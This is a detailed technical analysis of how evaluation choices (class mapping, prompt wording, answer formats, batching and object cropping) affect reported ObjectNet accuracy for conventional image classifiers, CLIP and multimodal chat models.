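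*Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023), which introduces a different test set, deliberately uses a more lenient rule. Its label "clock" covers all of ImageNet's clock classes, and a prediction is correct if the predicted class's name contains that word, as "wall clock" does. The paper acknowledges that this overestimates accuracy, but considers it good enough for its purpose because the models still do poorly.

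Using a stricter rule than any match can't change the overall score much, because only nine of the 113 labels correspond to more than one ImageNet class. If ResNet-152 gets 29% of the photographs with those nine labels right under any match, they contribute about 2.3 points to its score. Accepting only one class per label would remove some of those 2.3 points.

Excluding answers outside the 125 classes could matter more, because it affects every label. The general arguments about restricting the answer set apply here too. In the clock example, the restriction also partly repairs the mapping by removing a class that arguably should have counted as correct.

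As with the answer set, the same rule should apply to the ImageNet reference images. ImageNet normally counts calling a ballpoint a fountain pen as an error, but if any pen class is correct for a pen in ObjectNet, any pen class should also be correct for a pen in ImageNet. Merging classes also affects how much each label counts toward overall accuracy. The three pen classes make up 150 of the 6,250 validation images in the 125 classes, or 2.4%. In ObjectNet, pens are one of 113 labels, or about 0.9% of the images if the labels are of similar size.

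### What retraining shows about the mapping

Barbu and colleagues ran an experiment that largely avoids the mapping, although its purpose was to test how quickly a classifier could adapt to ObjectNet. They made a one-time exception to their ban on training with ObjectNet's images and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, which turns the features computed by the rest of the network into class scores. Trained on ObjectNet's labels, this layer can learn what workers meant by "chair" or "French press", and it no longer scores hundreds of unrelated ImageNet classes.

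On the overlapping classes, accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight training images per class, 45% with 16, and 50% with 64. Fixing the mapping can't account for the whole 21-point gain, and probably accounts for much less, because the new layer also adapts to the rooms and angles in ObjectNet and has fewer possible answers. Even after retraining, accuracy was about 19 to 24 points below the network's implied accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

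This comparison is limited because the last layer was trained on only 64 images per class, far fewer than ImageNet provides, and the rest of the network stayed fixed. A last layer trained on more images might do better. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that mismatched names caused most of the original drop.

### The red border

Every ObjectNet photograph has a thin red border, which the evaluator must remove before running a classifier. Barbu and colleagues added it so that people could recognise the images as test data and keep them out of training sets. Anyone who posts an ObjectNet image online must keep the border.

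Barbu and colleagues give the width of the red border around each ObjectNet image as one pixel, but according to a note on the dataset's Hugging Face page, it is two pixels wide in the original files. Trimming only one pixel therefore leaves a red line around the picture.

The border makes almost no difference with the standard resizing and centre crop, because the crop removes at least 16 pixels from each edge, including the border. It can remain if the evaluator shrinks the whole photograph to 224 pixels without cropping, but if the shorter side of the original measures 1,000 pixels, a two-pixel border becomes less than half a pixel wide. The border is therefore unlikely to explain a difference of several points between two published scores.

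### ResNet-50 scores from different papers

Published ObjectNet scores for a ResNet-50 can differ by ten points or more. The difference may come from how researchers trained the model rather than how evaluators scored it, because ResNet-50 is an architecture that can be trained in many ways.

*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021) reports a range of such scores. The researchers first trained networks, without labels, to give similar representations to differently altered copies of the same image. They then trained a linear classifier on top, using ImageNet's labels. MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV are methods for the first stage. An epoch is one pass through the training images. In some runs, the researchers also replaced the backgrounds of some training images with plain grey.

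| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 | ObjectNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2, 220 epochs | 67.7% | 14.4% |
| MoCo-v2, 800 epochs | 71.0% | 17.4% |
| SwAV, 800 epochs | 74.9% | 19.3% |
| SwAV, 800 epochs, grey backgrounds | 76.1% | 21.9% |
| BYOL, 1,000 epochs | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| BYOL, 1,000 epochs, grey backgrounds | 74.6% | 23.9% |

In a single comparison, ResNet-50s score from 14.4% to 23.9% on ObjectNet, so training alone can move the score by 9.5 points. Higher ImageNet accuracy doesn't guarantee a higher ObjectNet score. With grey backgrounds, BYOL is 1.5 points behind SwAV on ImageNet but 2 points ahead on ObjectNet.

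The highest score, about 24%, is sometimes relevant when comparing self-supervised methods, but it is not the score of the standard ResNet-50, which learns directly from ImageNet's labels. Using it as that network's baseline would mistake a difference in training for a difference in evaluation.

HyperAI's leaderboard *Image Classification On Objectnet* makes this confusion easy because it gives the model, the accuracy and the paper, but not the class mapping or the answer set. It lists 28.37% for a ResNet-50 trained with a version of MixUp, a method that blends pairs of training images and their labels, and 20.8% for a MoCo-v2 network. The second figure matches a result from Ryali and colleagues.

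The MixUp network is about 4.5 points ahead of the best network in the table. Training could explain the whole gap, since the differences within the table are larger, but the evaluation could also contribute. Accepting one class instead of several for the nine merged labels might lower the score by a point or two, and a different answer set might have a larger effect. Separating these explanations would require scoring the same trained ResNet-50 under each set of rules.

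ResNet-152's score of 29% is harder to explain. It has about three times as many layers as a ResNet-50 and is more accurate on ImageNet, yet it scored less than one point higher than the ResNet-50 trained with MixUp. MixUp may have made up for the smaller network. A difference in scoring could also have reduced the difference between the two scores. Borji noted in April 2020 that the code for the original ObjectNet paper was still unavailable, and he warned that his own code and image processing might differ from it.

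## Class names and answer formats for language-based models

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 fixed outputs. "Fork" is not one of them, so the classifier can give that answer only after retraining of the kind that Barbu and colleagues tried. Language-based models receive the possible answers as text, so an evaluator can give them ObjectNet's own labels without retraining. The evaluator then has to decide how to word those labels and, with a chat model, how to interpret the reply.

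### How CLIP turns names into a classifier

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together to predict which image belongs with which text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and matching images and texts end up with similar embeddings.

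To build a classifier, the evaluator passes the name of each class through the text encoder. If v(x) is the embedding of image x and w_c is the embedding of the name of class c, the score is

```
s(c, x) = cos(v(x), w_c) / τ
```

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The constant τ affects the probabilities after the softmax but not which class comes first.

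The embeddings w_c serve as the last-layer weights of a classifier. An ordinary classifier learns one set of weights per class from labelled images, so it has none for classes missing from its training labels. CLIP's text encoder produces weights for any name, so an evaluator can replace ImageNet's 1,000 names with ObjectNet's labels without training, and then needs no class mapping to score the ObjectNet photographs.

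### ImageNet's names or the test set's own

In 2021, Radford and colleagues measured how this flexibility affected CLIP's accuracy on seven shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch, and two sets of video frames called ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB. They first scored CLIP on all seven with a single classifier built from ImageNet's class names. Where a test set's label covered several ImageNet classes, they took the highest score among those classes, as Taori and colleagues had done. They then built a separate classifier for each test set from that set's own class names.

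The separate classifiers raised average effective robustness by 5 points. Effective robustness is accuracy beyond what ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy achieve. Radford and colleagues note that a few datasets account for most of the increase. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.3 points.

Nearly all the rest came from the two video sets, Youtube-BB and ImageNet-Vid, judging by other scores in the paper. Radford and colleagues also trained a last layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labels, and its results on these sets did not differ significantly from those of the classifier built from ImageNet's names. The trained version averages 65.9% on Youtube-BB and 83.2% on ImageNet-Vid, while CLIP with each set's own names averages 91.9% and 92.3%. Using each set's own names therefore added about 26 points on Youtube-BB and 9 on ImageNet-Vid. Adding ObjectNet's 2.3 points and averaging over all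 seven sets gives 5.3, close to the reported average, which leaves almost nothing for the other four sets.

This makes sense because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R already use ImageNet's classes, while the video sets have much broader ones. The Youtube-BB label "person", for example, is mapped to the ImageNet classes for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, so someone in ordinary clothes matches none of them. The 5-point average comes mostly from video labels like this one, and the figure for ObjectNet is 2.3.

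A difference of 2.3 points can still matter when comparing models. CLIP's published ObjectNet accuracy is 72.3%, compared with 68.5% for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a strong classifier with fixed outputs. CLIP's figure evidently comes from using ObjectNet's own class names, because subtracting 2.3 points gives 70.0%, and then subtracting the 3.8 points that Radford and colleagues report losing with the trained last layer gives that version's published 66.2%. With ImageNet's names, CLIP's lead over the EfficientNet would have been 1.5 points instead of 3.8. Some of the difference may also come from the number of possible answers, since a classifier built only from the 113 overlapping labels has far fewer wrong answers to choose from than one with 1,000 classes.

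Using a test set's own class names also makes its accuracy less comparable with the ImageNet reference. If CLIP is given the label "chair" as an option on ObjectNet but has to choose between "barber chair", "folding chair" and "rocking chair" on ImageNet, the naming task is easier on ObjectNet, which affects the gap. An evaluator can avoid this by also using ObjectNet's names to score the matching ImageNet images.

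### The wording of the prompt

A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. If both are called "crane", CLIP gives them identical embeddings and therefore identical scores for every image.

Class names also differ from the texts CLIP learned from, which were usually full sentences. Radford and colleagues found that using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings, such as "a photo of a big {label}", added another 3.5 points. Together, these changes raised accuracy by nearly 5 points without changing the model or the images.

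Prompt wording may not help accuracy equally on ImageNet and a shifted set. "A photo of a lighthouse" describes an ordinary ImageNet picture better than an ImageNet-R cartoon, so this prompt could raise ImageNet accuracy more and widen the gap. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) tests each model with bare names and with the 80 phrasings, and reports the higher accuracy. This is a reasonable way to avoid penalising a model for an unsuitable prompt, but if the better wording differs between ImageNet and the shifted set, the gap includes a change of prompt as well as a change of images.

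### Three answer formats for chat models

Multimodal chat models, such as GPT-4o, accept images and reply in text. They don't normally give the evaluator a score for every class, so the evaluator has to turn the reply into a class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared three ways of doing this on ordinary ImageNet images:

- With free text, the model names the main object as specifically as it can, without seeing any list. A text encoder then embeds the reply, and the ImageNet class with the nearest embedding becomes the answer.
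- With the full list, the prompt contains all 1,000 class names and the model has to return one of them. Under the strict rule, any reply that doesn't match a listed name, ignoring capitals, counts as wrong. Under a more lenient rule, the evaluator maps such a reply to the nearest class name, as with free text.
- With multiple choice, the model sees four names, one of which is correct, and returns a letter. The three wrong options are called distractors.

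The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, using ImageNet's original labels. Corrected labels raise the chat models' scores more than they raise conventional classifiers' scores. The first three columns cover 31,250 images from 625 classes, and the last two cover a sample with one image per class.

| Model | Free text | Full list, strict | Full list, nearest name | Four options, random | Four options, hard |
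|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 99.6 | 90.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 99.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 99.3 | 85.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 99.3 | 79.9 |

A fifth model, PaliGemma 2, got 37.1% with free text. Its input limit was too short for the full list.

The answer format changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Of the four models, InternVL3.5 ranks second with the full list under the strict rule but last with free text. LLaVA-OneVision scores 18.6 points higher with free text, while GPT-4o scores 4.5 points lower.

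LLaVA-OneVision has trouble with the list mostly because it gives answers that aren't on it. These make up 26.8% of its answers, compared with 10.5% for Qwen3-VL, 5.3% for GPT-4o and 0.9% for InternVL3.5. Some of these off-list answers are close to a listed name. About a third of GPT-4o's off-list answers contain only part of a listed name, and a few use a different common version of ImageNet's class names than the one in the prompt. Others name something that ImageNet has no class for, such as "seagull".

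Free-text accuracy depends on the text encoder, a separate model used to map each reply to the nearest class name. Qwen3-VL's free-text accuracy ranges from 57.7% to 68.7%, depending on the encoder and on whether the class names are embedded with prompt phrasings like CLIP's. Kisel and colleagues use the best encoder for each chat model, so their free-text scores are close to the best this method could give.

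### How the distractors set the difficulty

With randomly chosen distractors, all four models score above 99%, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. LLaVA-OneVision gets 42.6% of the same 625 images right when it has to choose from the full list.

Kisel and colleagues made the distractors harder by choosing classes that EVA-02, a highly accurate conventional classifier, tends to confuse with the correct one. This lowered accuracy by 9 points for GPT-4o and by 19 for LLaVA-OneVision. They also tried an earlier method, which uses the language model BERT to pick the class names closest in meaning. This gives difficult options for some classes, such as "typewriter keyboard" for "computer keyboard", but for "lens cap" it gives "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which look nothing like a lens cap. Accuracy with these distractors was 88.6% to 95.9%, between the results for the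 easier distractors and for those chosen using EVA-02.

Multiple choice with four options restricts the answer far more than choosing from the 200 classes of ImageNet-A does. The options also differ from image to image, and the evaluator needs the correct label to write them. Multiple choice is therefore a poor way to measure a robustness gap. A model could score 99% on ordinary images and 97% on shifted ones, a loss of only two points, but lose 20 points when choosing from the full list.

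### Batches and reply codes

Evaluators often put several images in one request to save money. Kisel and colleagues found that this made little difference to GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, but LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% with one image per request to 27.2% with ten. Filling each batch with images from a single class raised accuracy from 75.8% to 86.0% for GPT-4o and from 63.5% to 77.0% for Qwen3-VL, because the models often gave the whole batch the same label. An evaluator who loads images one class folder at a time could produce this advantage by accident.

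Asking for a class number instead of a name also lowers accuracy, by 4 points for GPT-4o and from 42.6% to 7.7% for LLaVA-OneVision. Changing the answer format doesn't make LLaVA-OneVision worse at recognizing the images, so at least 34.9 points of its error when answering with numbers are unrelated to vision.

List length can also be misstated when one paper cites another's results. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) cites ImageNet accuracies of 60.6% for GPT-4V, an earlier chat model, and 74.8% for a large CLIP, with all 1,000 options in the prompt. The figures appear to come from a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, but Kisel and colleagues say that study listed only 100 classes. GPT-4V's 60.6% would be a much weaker result with 100 options than with 1,000.

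### Chat models on ImageNet-R

In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) tested seven chat models on shifted images, including those in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They listed every possible class in the prompt, sent images in batches, and used a small validation set to choose the best prompt for each model. The table shows some of their top-1 accuracies. Model Soups is a specialised image classifier, and OpenCLIP H is an open version of CLIP.

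| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups ViT-G | 90.9% | 95.5% | 74.2% |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4% | 93.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 84.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 82.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% |

All six models score higher on ImageNet-R's renditions than on ordinary photographs, and Llama 3.2's robustness gap would be minus 15.9 points. However, the set of photographs isn't matched to ImageNet-R's 200 classes, and the ImageNet-R prompt may also have listed fewer class names, so the negative gap doesn't show that Llama 3.2 recognises cartoons better than photographs.

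ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so its scores are easier to compare with the first column. The gap is 16.7 points for Model Soups, 9.9 for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama 3.2, although Llama is the least accurate of the six models on both datasets.

Errors in following the format could help explain such a small gap. Suppose a model recognises 80% of ordinary images and 60% of shifted ones, but a quarter of its replies are unusable for reasons unrelated to the image. Its measured accuracies would be 60% and 45%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15. The gap can widen instead if unusable replies are more common on shifted images. If 40% of replies to shifted images were unusable, and still a quarter of replies to ordinary ones, measured accuracy on shifted images would be 36% and the gap 24 points. A higher rate on shifted images is plausible, because Kisel and colleagues found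 more off-list replies on images whose original label was wrong or that showed no ImageNet class at all.

Ramachandran and colleagues found that another of their models, o4-mini, did better with smaller batches, so its 56.1% on ImageNet-R partly reflects batch size. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, a 2025 paper that uses a different test set, also gives chat models all 1,000 names, but sends one image at a time and tells the model to guess if uncertain. Kisel and colleagues present their study as the first to use the full list, although both papers came out earlier.

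All the chat models in these comparisons are now fairly old. Kisel and colleagues chose GPT-4o over GPT-5 because of problems with OpenAI's interface. Their results are better evidence of how much the format can matter than of how well current models recognise objects.

### Should each model get the format that suits it?

Giving every model the same input can favour one of them. *VLM2Vec* (2024) converts chat models into embedding models, which match images with candidate answers much as CLIP does. Its ten classification tasks include ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and *MMEmb-R1* (2026) tests models of the same kind on those two sets and ObjectNet. Adding a written instruction lowers CLIP's average over the ten tasks from 42.8% to 17.4% and raises the converted chat model's from 36.7% to 50.4%. CLIP therefore leads when neither model gets an instruction but falls far behind when both do. The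 most informative comparison is probably the one that gives each model its better format, in which the converted model scores 50.4% and CLIP 42.8%.

The same approach has a drawback when one of the models has fixed outputs. EfficientNetV2-XL, a conventional classifier that can answer in only one way, scores 85.3% on Kisel and colleagues' images. LLaVA-OneVision trails it by 41.9 points with the strict list but by 23.3 with free text. For GPT-4o, choosing the best format reduces the deficit only from 9.9 points to 8.9. A fixed-output model can't answer outside its list, so counting every out-of-list reply from a chat model as a visual error exaggerates the chat model's weakness. But for someone who needs a label from a fixed list, an unusable reply is still a failure unless their software maps it to the nearest class.

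Evaluators can also put the specialised model under the chat model's constraints. Ramachandran and colleagues did this for object detection, after having chat models locate objects by repeatedly choosing cells in a grid. Limiting a specialised detector, Co-DETR, to the same grid lowered its average precision, a measure of how accurately it finds and outlines objects, from 80.2 to 51.5. GPT-4o scored 31.9, so more than half of the original difference came from the grid. Classification needs less adjustment, because a fixed-output classifier already chooses from the full list, and an evaluator can limit it to the same four options as a chat model by comparing only those four scores.

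When measuring a robustness gap, evaluators can use different answer formats for different models, but each model should keep the same format for both sets of images. If an evaluator tested LLaVA-OneVision on ordinary images with the strict list and on the same images with free text, the "gap" would be minus 18.6 points even though the images had not changed. Evaluators should also choose the format on separate images, as Ramachandran and colleagues did with their prompts, because picking the best score on each test set gives the prompted model several attempts and the fixed-output model only one.

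ObjectNet is the hardest case because its own labels suit a prompted model, but a fixed-output model cannot use them. Using these labels is fair when comparing how well the two systems name household objects. A comparison of how much accuracy each loses when the photographs change also requires scoring the prompted model with ImageNet's names and the same class mapping as the fixed-output model.

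## Cropping ObjectNet photographs to the labelled object

The ObjectNet scores so far come from whole photographs, usually after the standard resizing and centre crop. But workers took these photographs at home, so a picture labelled "banana" may also show a toaster and a chopping board. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Ali Borji argued that these extra objects make the comparison with ImageNet unfair. He drew a box round the labelled object and ran classifiers on the part inside the box. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points or by 20 to 30 points, depending on whose full-frame scores he compared it with. A year later, *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) extended the study for the machine-learning conference ICLR.

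### Finding an object and naming it

Object recognition means naming the object in a picture, while object detection means drawing a box around every object and naming each one. The two tasks use different models, datasets and metrics. Barbu and colleagues call their six networks "object detectors", but all six are classifiers. Borji thinks the team should have either run the classifiers on single objects or run real detectors on the scenes and scored them by average precision.

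His reason for cropping is that ImageNet photographs often show one object from close up, while an ObjectNet scene can show several. A classifier can recognise every object in such a scene and still name one that isn't the labelled object. The score on uncropped photographs therefore combines failures to recognise the labelled object with failures to pick it out from the others.

Borji writes that ObjectNet's images appear more cluttered than ImageNet's, but he did not measure the difference. He had no count of the objects in ObjectNet's images because the dataset labels only one object per photograph, and he grants that many ImageNet photographs also show several objects. His premise is still plausible, since people's kitchens and bedrooms are full of things.

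Borji also proposed showing a model the whole scene with the object's box marked and asking it to name the object inside. Like cropping, this would remove the need to search for the object, but it would keep the surroundings, which people use to recognise objects and which a crop mostly discards.

### Boxes and networks

Borji drew one box in each of the 18,574 photographs with one of the 113 overlapping labels. If several objects of the labelled class were close together, such as chairs round a table, he tried to include them all. An object crop can therefore contain four chairs and most of the table. It can also contain a hand, because workers often held the object up to the camera.

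Borji tested six networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and MNASNet. AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 are also among the six that Barbu and colleagues tested. Borji used ready-made versions from PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and did not retrain them. He also did not use test-time augmentation, which combines a network's answers on several altered copies of an image.

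The original ObjectNet code was unavailable, so Borji ran his networks on the whole photographs as well as on the crops. He could then compare the crop scores with both his own whole-photograph scores and the published ones.

### Two full-frame baselines

The two comparisons use the same crop scores and differ only in what they subtract:

```
gain over the published scores = crop (Borji) − full frame (Barbu and colleagues) ≈ 10 to 15 points
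gain within Borji's own code   = crop (Borji) − full frame (Borji)                ≈ 20 to 30 points
```

Borji writes these gains as percentages, but they are evidently percentage points, like the original drop. His 2020 preprint gives the gain over the published scores as about 10 points in one place and 10 to 15 in another. Together, the two comparisons imply that his full-frame scores are roughly 10 to 15 points lower than the published full-frame scores.

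The comparison within Borji's own code isolates the effect of cropping, because the network, photographs, class mapping and scoring stay the same. In his conference slides, Borji calls it the "fair comparison" for this reason. In the comparison with the published scores, the code also changes, so the 10 to 15 points combine the effect of cropping with the effect of everything else Borji did differently.

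Barbu and colleagues reported a drop of 40 to 45 points, and the crops score 10 to 15 points above the accuracy behind that drop. This is the gain to subtract from the published drop, since the larger gain of 20 to 30 points is measured from a lower starting score. A reader could easily subtract the wrong figure after reading a short summary such as the one in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022), which reports the drop of 40 to 45 points and the improvement of 20 to 30 but leaves out the smaller gain.

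Borji suggests that his full-frame scores may be lower than those of Barbu and colleagues because they normalised their images differently or used test-time augmentation. Resizing is another possible cause. A script in his GitHub repository, written for a later experiment, squeezes the whole photograph into 224 by 224 pixels without preserving its proportions or taking a centre crop. If he did the same in the main experiment, the objects reached the network narrower and smaller than under the standard procedure.

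Suppose a photograph measures 1,600 by 1,200 pixels and the box round a teapot measures 400 by 400. The teapot then reaches the network at one of these sizes:

| Processing | Size of the teapot in pixels |
|---|---|
| Standard resizing and centre crop | 85 × 85 |
| Whole photograph squeezed to 224 × 224 | 56 × 75 |
| Object crop resized to 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 |

Squeezing leaves the teapot with only 57% of the pixels it would have under the standard procedure, but it keeps a teapot near the edge of the photograph in the picture. On balance, squeezing probably lowers full-frame accuracy, which makes the gain from cropping look larger. So even the like-for-like comparison measures more than the removal of clutter, since the crop also makes the object much bigger and, if its box is roughly square, restores its proportions.

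### Scores for single classes and networks

Cropping has its largest effect on the banana class, where accuracy rises 43.4 points, from 26.88% on the whole photographs to 70.3% on the crops. Bananas are the second easiest class when cropped. Borji does not say which network produced these figures or whether they are top-1 or top-5, so they are best read as an illustration.

Safety pins are the easiest class for almost every network, with or without the crop. Borji found that most of these photographs show a single pin, often held between someone's fingers. That fits his explanation, because a photograph with no other objects should be easy even without cropping. But this is only one class, and a pin held up to the camera is likely to be large and in focus, which could also make it easy to recognize.

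Borji charts the six networks' overall scores, so few exact figures are available. HyperAI's leaderboard for the cropped photographs, *Image Classification On Objectnet Bounding*, lists 61.5% top-5 accuracy for his ResNet-152. An old network like AlexNet evidently misses most objects even when the photographs are cropped. The partial AlexNet run in Borji's repository, also on crops, averages 14.0% top-1 and 30.3% top-5 over 26 labels. Each label has the same weight in that average, including one with just three photographs. AlexNet's first guess was right for 44.3% of the bananas and 33.3% of the remote controls, but only 6.3% of the alarm clocks and 3.5% of the desk lamps.

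### The same boxes with stronger networks

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) provides a useful check because it reports results for 15 networks on the photographs both at full frame and cropped to Borji's boxes. BiT trains a network on a large collection of images and then adapts it to a particular task. BiT-S was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, BiT-M on 14.2 million images and BiT-L on about 300 million. The networks are ResNets of different depths and widths. For example, R152x4 has 152 layers and is four times as wide as usual.

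For the full-frame scores, Kolesnikov and colleagues shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 512 pixels, then cropped it to the central 480 × 480 pixels. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Network | BiT-S full | BiT-S crop | BiT-M full | BiT-M crop | BiT-L full | BiT-L crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50x1 | 30.8 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 37.6 | 42.5 |
| R101x1 | 32.2 | 37.4 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 54.6 | 49.1 |
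| R50x3 | 33.7 | 38.4 | 40.3 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R101x3 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.5 | 54.6 | 60.4 |
| R152x4 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 58.7 | 63.8 |

The full-frame score for BiT-L R101x1 looks like a misprint. It is identical to that of the much wider R101x3 in both top-1 and top-5 accuracy, and it is the only score that falls after cropping. For the other networks, cropping adds 4.3 to 6.9 points, with an average of 5.6.

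This is about half of Borji's smaller figure and about a quarter of his larger one. BiT-L's extra training data can't explain the difference, because BiT-S was trained on the same ImageNet images as Borji's networks and gained no more from the crop than BiT-L did. Image size is a more likely explanation. With the resizing that Kolesnikov and colleagues used, the teapot in the example would measure 171 by 171 pixels at full frame, about seven times as many pixels as in the squeezed photograph, so the crop would have much less detail to restore.

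Borji's ResNet-152 has 61.5% top-5 accuracy on the crops, close to the 58.7% to 64.4% of the five BiT-S networks. The scores differ more on the whole photographs. If cropping raised ResNet-152's accuracy by 20 to 30 points within Borji's code, its full-frame top-5 accuracy was only about 32% to 42%, whereas even the smallest BiT-S network reached 51.8%. Borji's larger gain therefore seems to come mostly from unusually low full-frame scores. This is only a rough check because the ranges are rounded and cover several networks, but it makes 20 to 30 points a poor guide to how much cropping would help a network with ordinary image processing.

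Borji expected the objection that top-5 accuracy already allows for several objects in a scene, and replied that it does so only partly. In the BiT results, cropping raises top-5 accuracy by 5.1 to 8.5 points, and every network (leaving out the misprint) gains at least as much in top-5 accuracy as in top-1. If the classifier usually put the toaster first and the banana second, the photograph would already count as correct under top-5 scoring, and cropping would add little. In many photographs the right class evidently wasn't among the five highest scores before cropping. This is consistent with Borji's reply, but also with the simpler explanation that the object was too small or partly outside the centre crop.

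Cropping hardly changes how the networks rank. Within BiT-S and within BiT-M, the five networks rank in the same order on the full frames and on the crops, as do the BiT-L networks if the doubtful entry is excluded. Training data matters far more, since moving from BiT-S to BiT-L raises R152x4's full-frame accuracy by 22.7 points.

### How much of the gap the crop removes

The share of the gap that cropping removes is the gain divided by the full-frame gap. In the comparison with the published scores, that gap is the original 40 to 45 points, so a gain of 10 to 15 points removes between 22% (10/45) and 38% (15/40) of it and leaves 25 to 35 points.

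The calculation is less direct for the comparison within Borji's own code, because his lower full-frame scores imply a larger initial gap. The crop scores are the same, so the gap after cropping is again 25 to 35 points. Adding the gain of 20 to 30 points gives a full-frame gap of 45 to 65 points, and cropping removes 36% to 55% of it. This assumes that models would score the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs with his image processing as with the original. If squeezing those photographs lowered their scores too, both gaps would be smaller and cropping would remove a larger share.

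Borji also estimated the result if Barbu and colleagues ran their own code on the boxes. He added 30 points, the top of his own range, to their published scores and concluded that a gap of at least 15 points would remain. This is an extrapolation, because he did not have the code to test it. He evidently subtracted the 30 points from a drop of 45, but his figures put the drop at 40 to 45, so the gap could be as small as 10. With a gain of only 20 points, the gap would be 20 to 25.

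The paper gives the ImageNet accuracy of the BiT R152x4 networks as 81.3% for BiT-S, 85.4% for BiT-M and 87.5% for BiT-L. These figures cover all 1,000 classes, so the gaps are probably slightly larger, and the shares slightly smaller, than with a matched reference.

| Comparison | Full-frame gap | Gain from the crop | Share removed | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borji's crops and the published scores | 40–45 | 10–15 | 22–38% | 25–35 |
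| Borji's crops and his own full-frame scores | 45–65 | 20–30 | 36–55% | 25–35 |
| Borji's own gain added to the published scores (extrapolation) | 40–45 | 20–30 | 44–75% | 10–25 |
| BiT-S R152x4 | 45.3 | 5.6 | 12% | 39.7 |
| BiT-M R152x4 | 38.4 | 5.8 | 15% | 32.6 |
| BiT-L R152x4 | 28.8 | 5.1 | 18% | 23.7 |

The extrapolated row is the weakest because it assumes that a gain of up to 30 points from a low starting score would be just as large from a higher one. The smallest BiT-S network starts at 30.8%, close to the 29% that Barbu and colleagues report for ResNet-152, and gains 4.3 points from cropping. To close most of the gap, cropping would have had to raise scores much more under Barbu and colleagues' own code.

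The crop removes a larger share of the BiT gap in top-5 accuracy than in top-1. For BiT-L, it removes 28% of the top-5 gap (5.1 of 18.5 points) and 18% of the top-1 gap. The gain happens to be 5.1 points on both measures, but the top-5 gap is smaller because BiT-L reaches 98.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. An evaluator who reports only the share can therefore make the crop look more or less important by choosing the measure.

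For BiT, the choice of network affects the remaining gap more than cropping does. BiT-L's gap on the uncropped photographs is nearly 11 points smaller than BiT-S's gap on the crops.

Borji concluded that deep networks "still suffer drastically" on ObjectNet and that the dataset remains a good test. He did not claim that cropping explained the drop. While drawing the boxes, he noticed difficulties that cropping does not remove. Hands cover parts of objects, some rooms are dim, and a moving fan looks unlike a fan at rest. He could identify some pet food containers only by reading the packaging. Some labels are also hard to tell apart, such as padlock and combination lock, envelope and letter, or the various kinds of towel, and a few are wrong.

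### Masks, noise and object detectors

A box still includes some background in its corners. For the 2021 version, Borji tested whether removing that background too would help further. He used 100 images from each of ten classes in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. He trained three copies of ResNet-18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet. One was trained on whole images, one on object crops, and one on the object alone against a dark background. He used 70 images per class for training and the other 30 for testing. Accuracy was higher with crops than with whole images, and highest with the outlined objects.

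On ObjectNet, the crops may have helped partly because they look more like the ImageNet photographs the networks were trained on. The COCO experiment controlled for this by training and testing each network on the same kind of input, and tighter framing still gave better results. But the test had only 300 images, and Borji says that the result needs checking on a larger scale.

He also tested whether cropping helps networks cope with distorted images. He took 1,130 ObjectNet photographs, ten per label, and applied 14 kinds of distortion, including blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression. The networks were more accurate on the distorted crops than on the distorted whole photographs. On crops, they also better withstood the fast gradient sign method, an attack that changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error.

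Part of the advantage of cropping under distortion may come from the object's larger size. Borji's script for these tests resizes each image before distorting it. The noise and blur are therefore equally strong in both conditions, but a teapot that measures 56 by 75 pixels in the whole photograph measures 224 by 224 in the crop. A blur a few pixels wide can erase the spout of the small teapot and barely soften the large one. Distorting the photograph before cropping would better test whether the surroundings make a network less robust to distortion.

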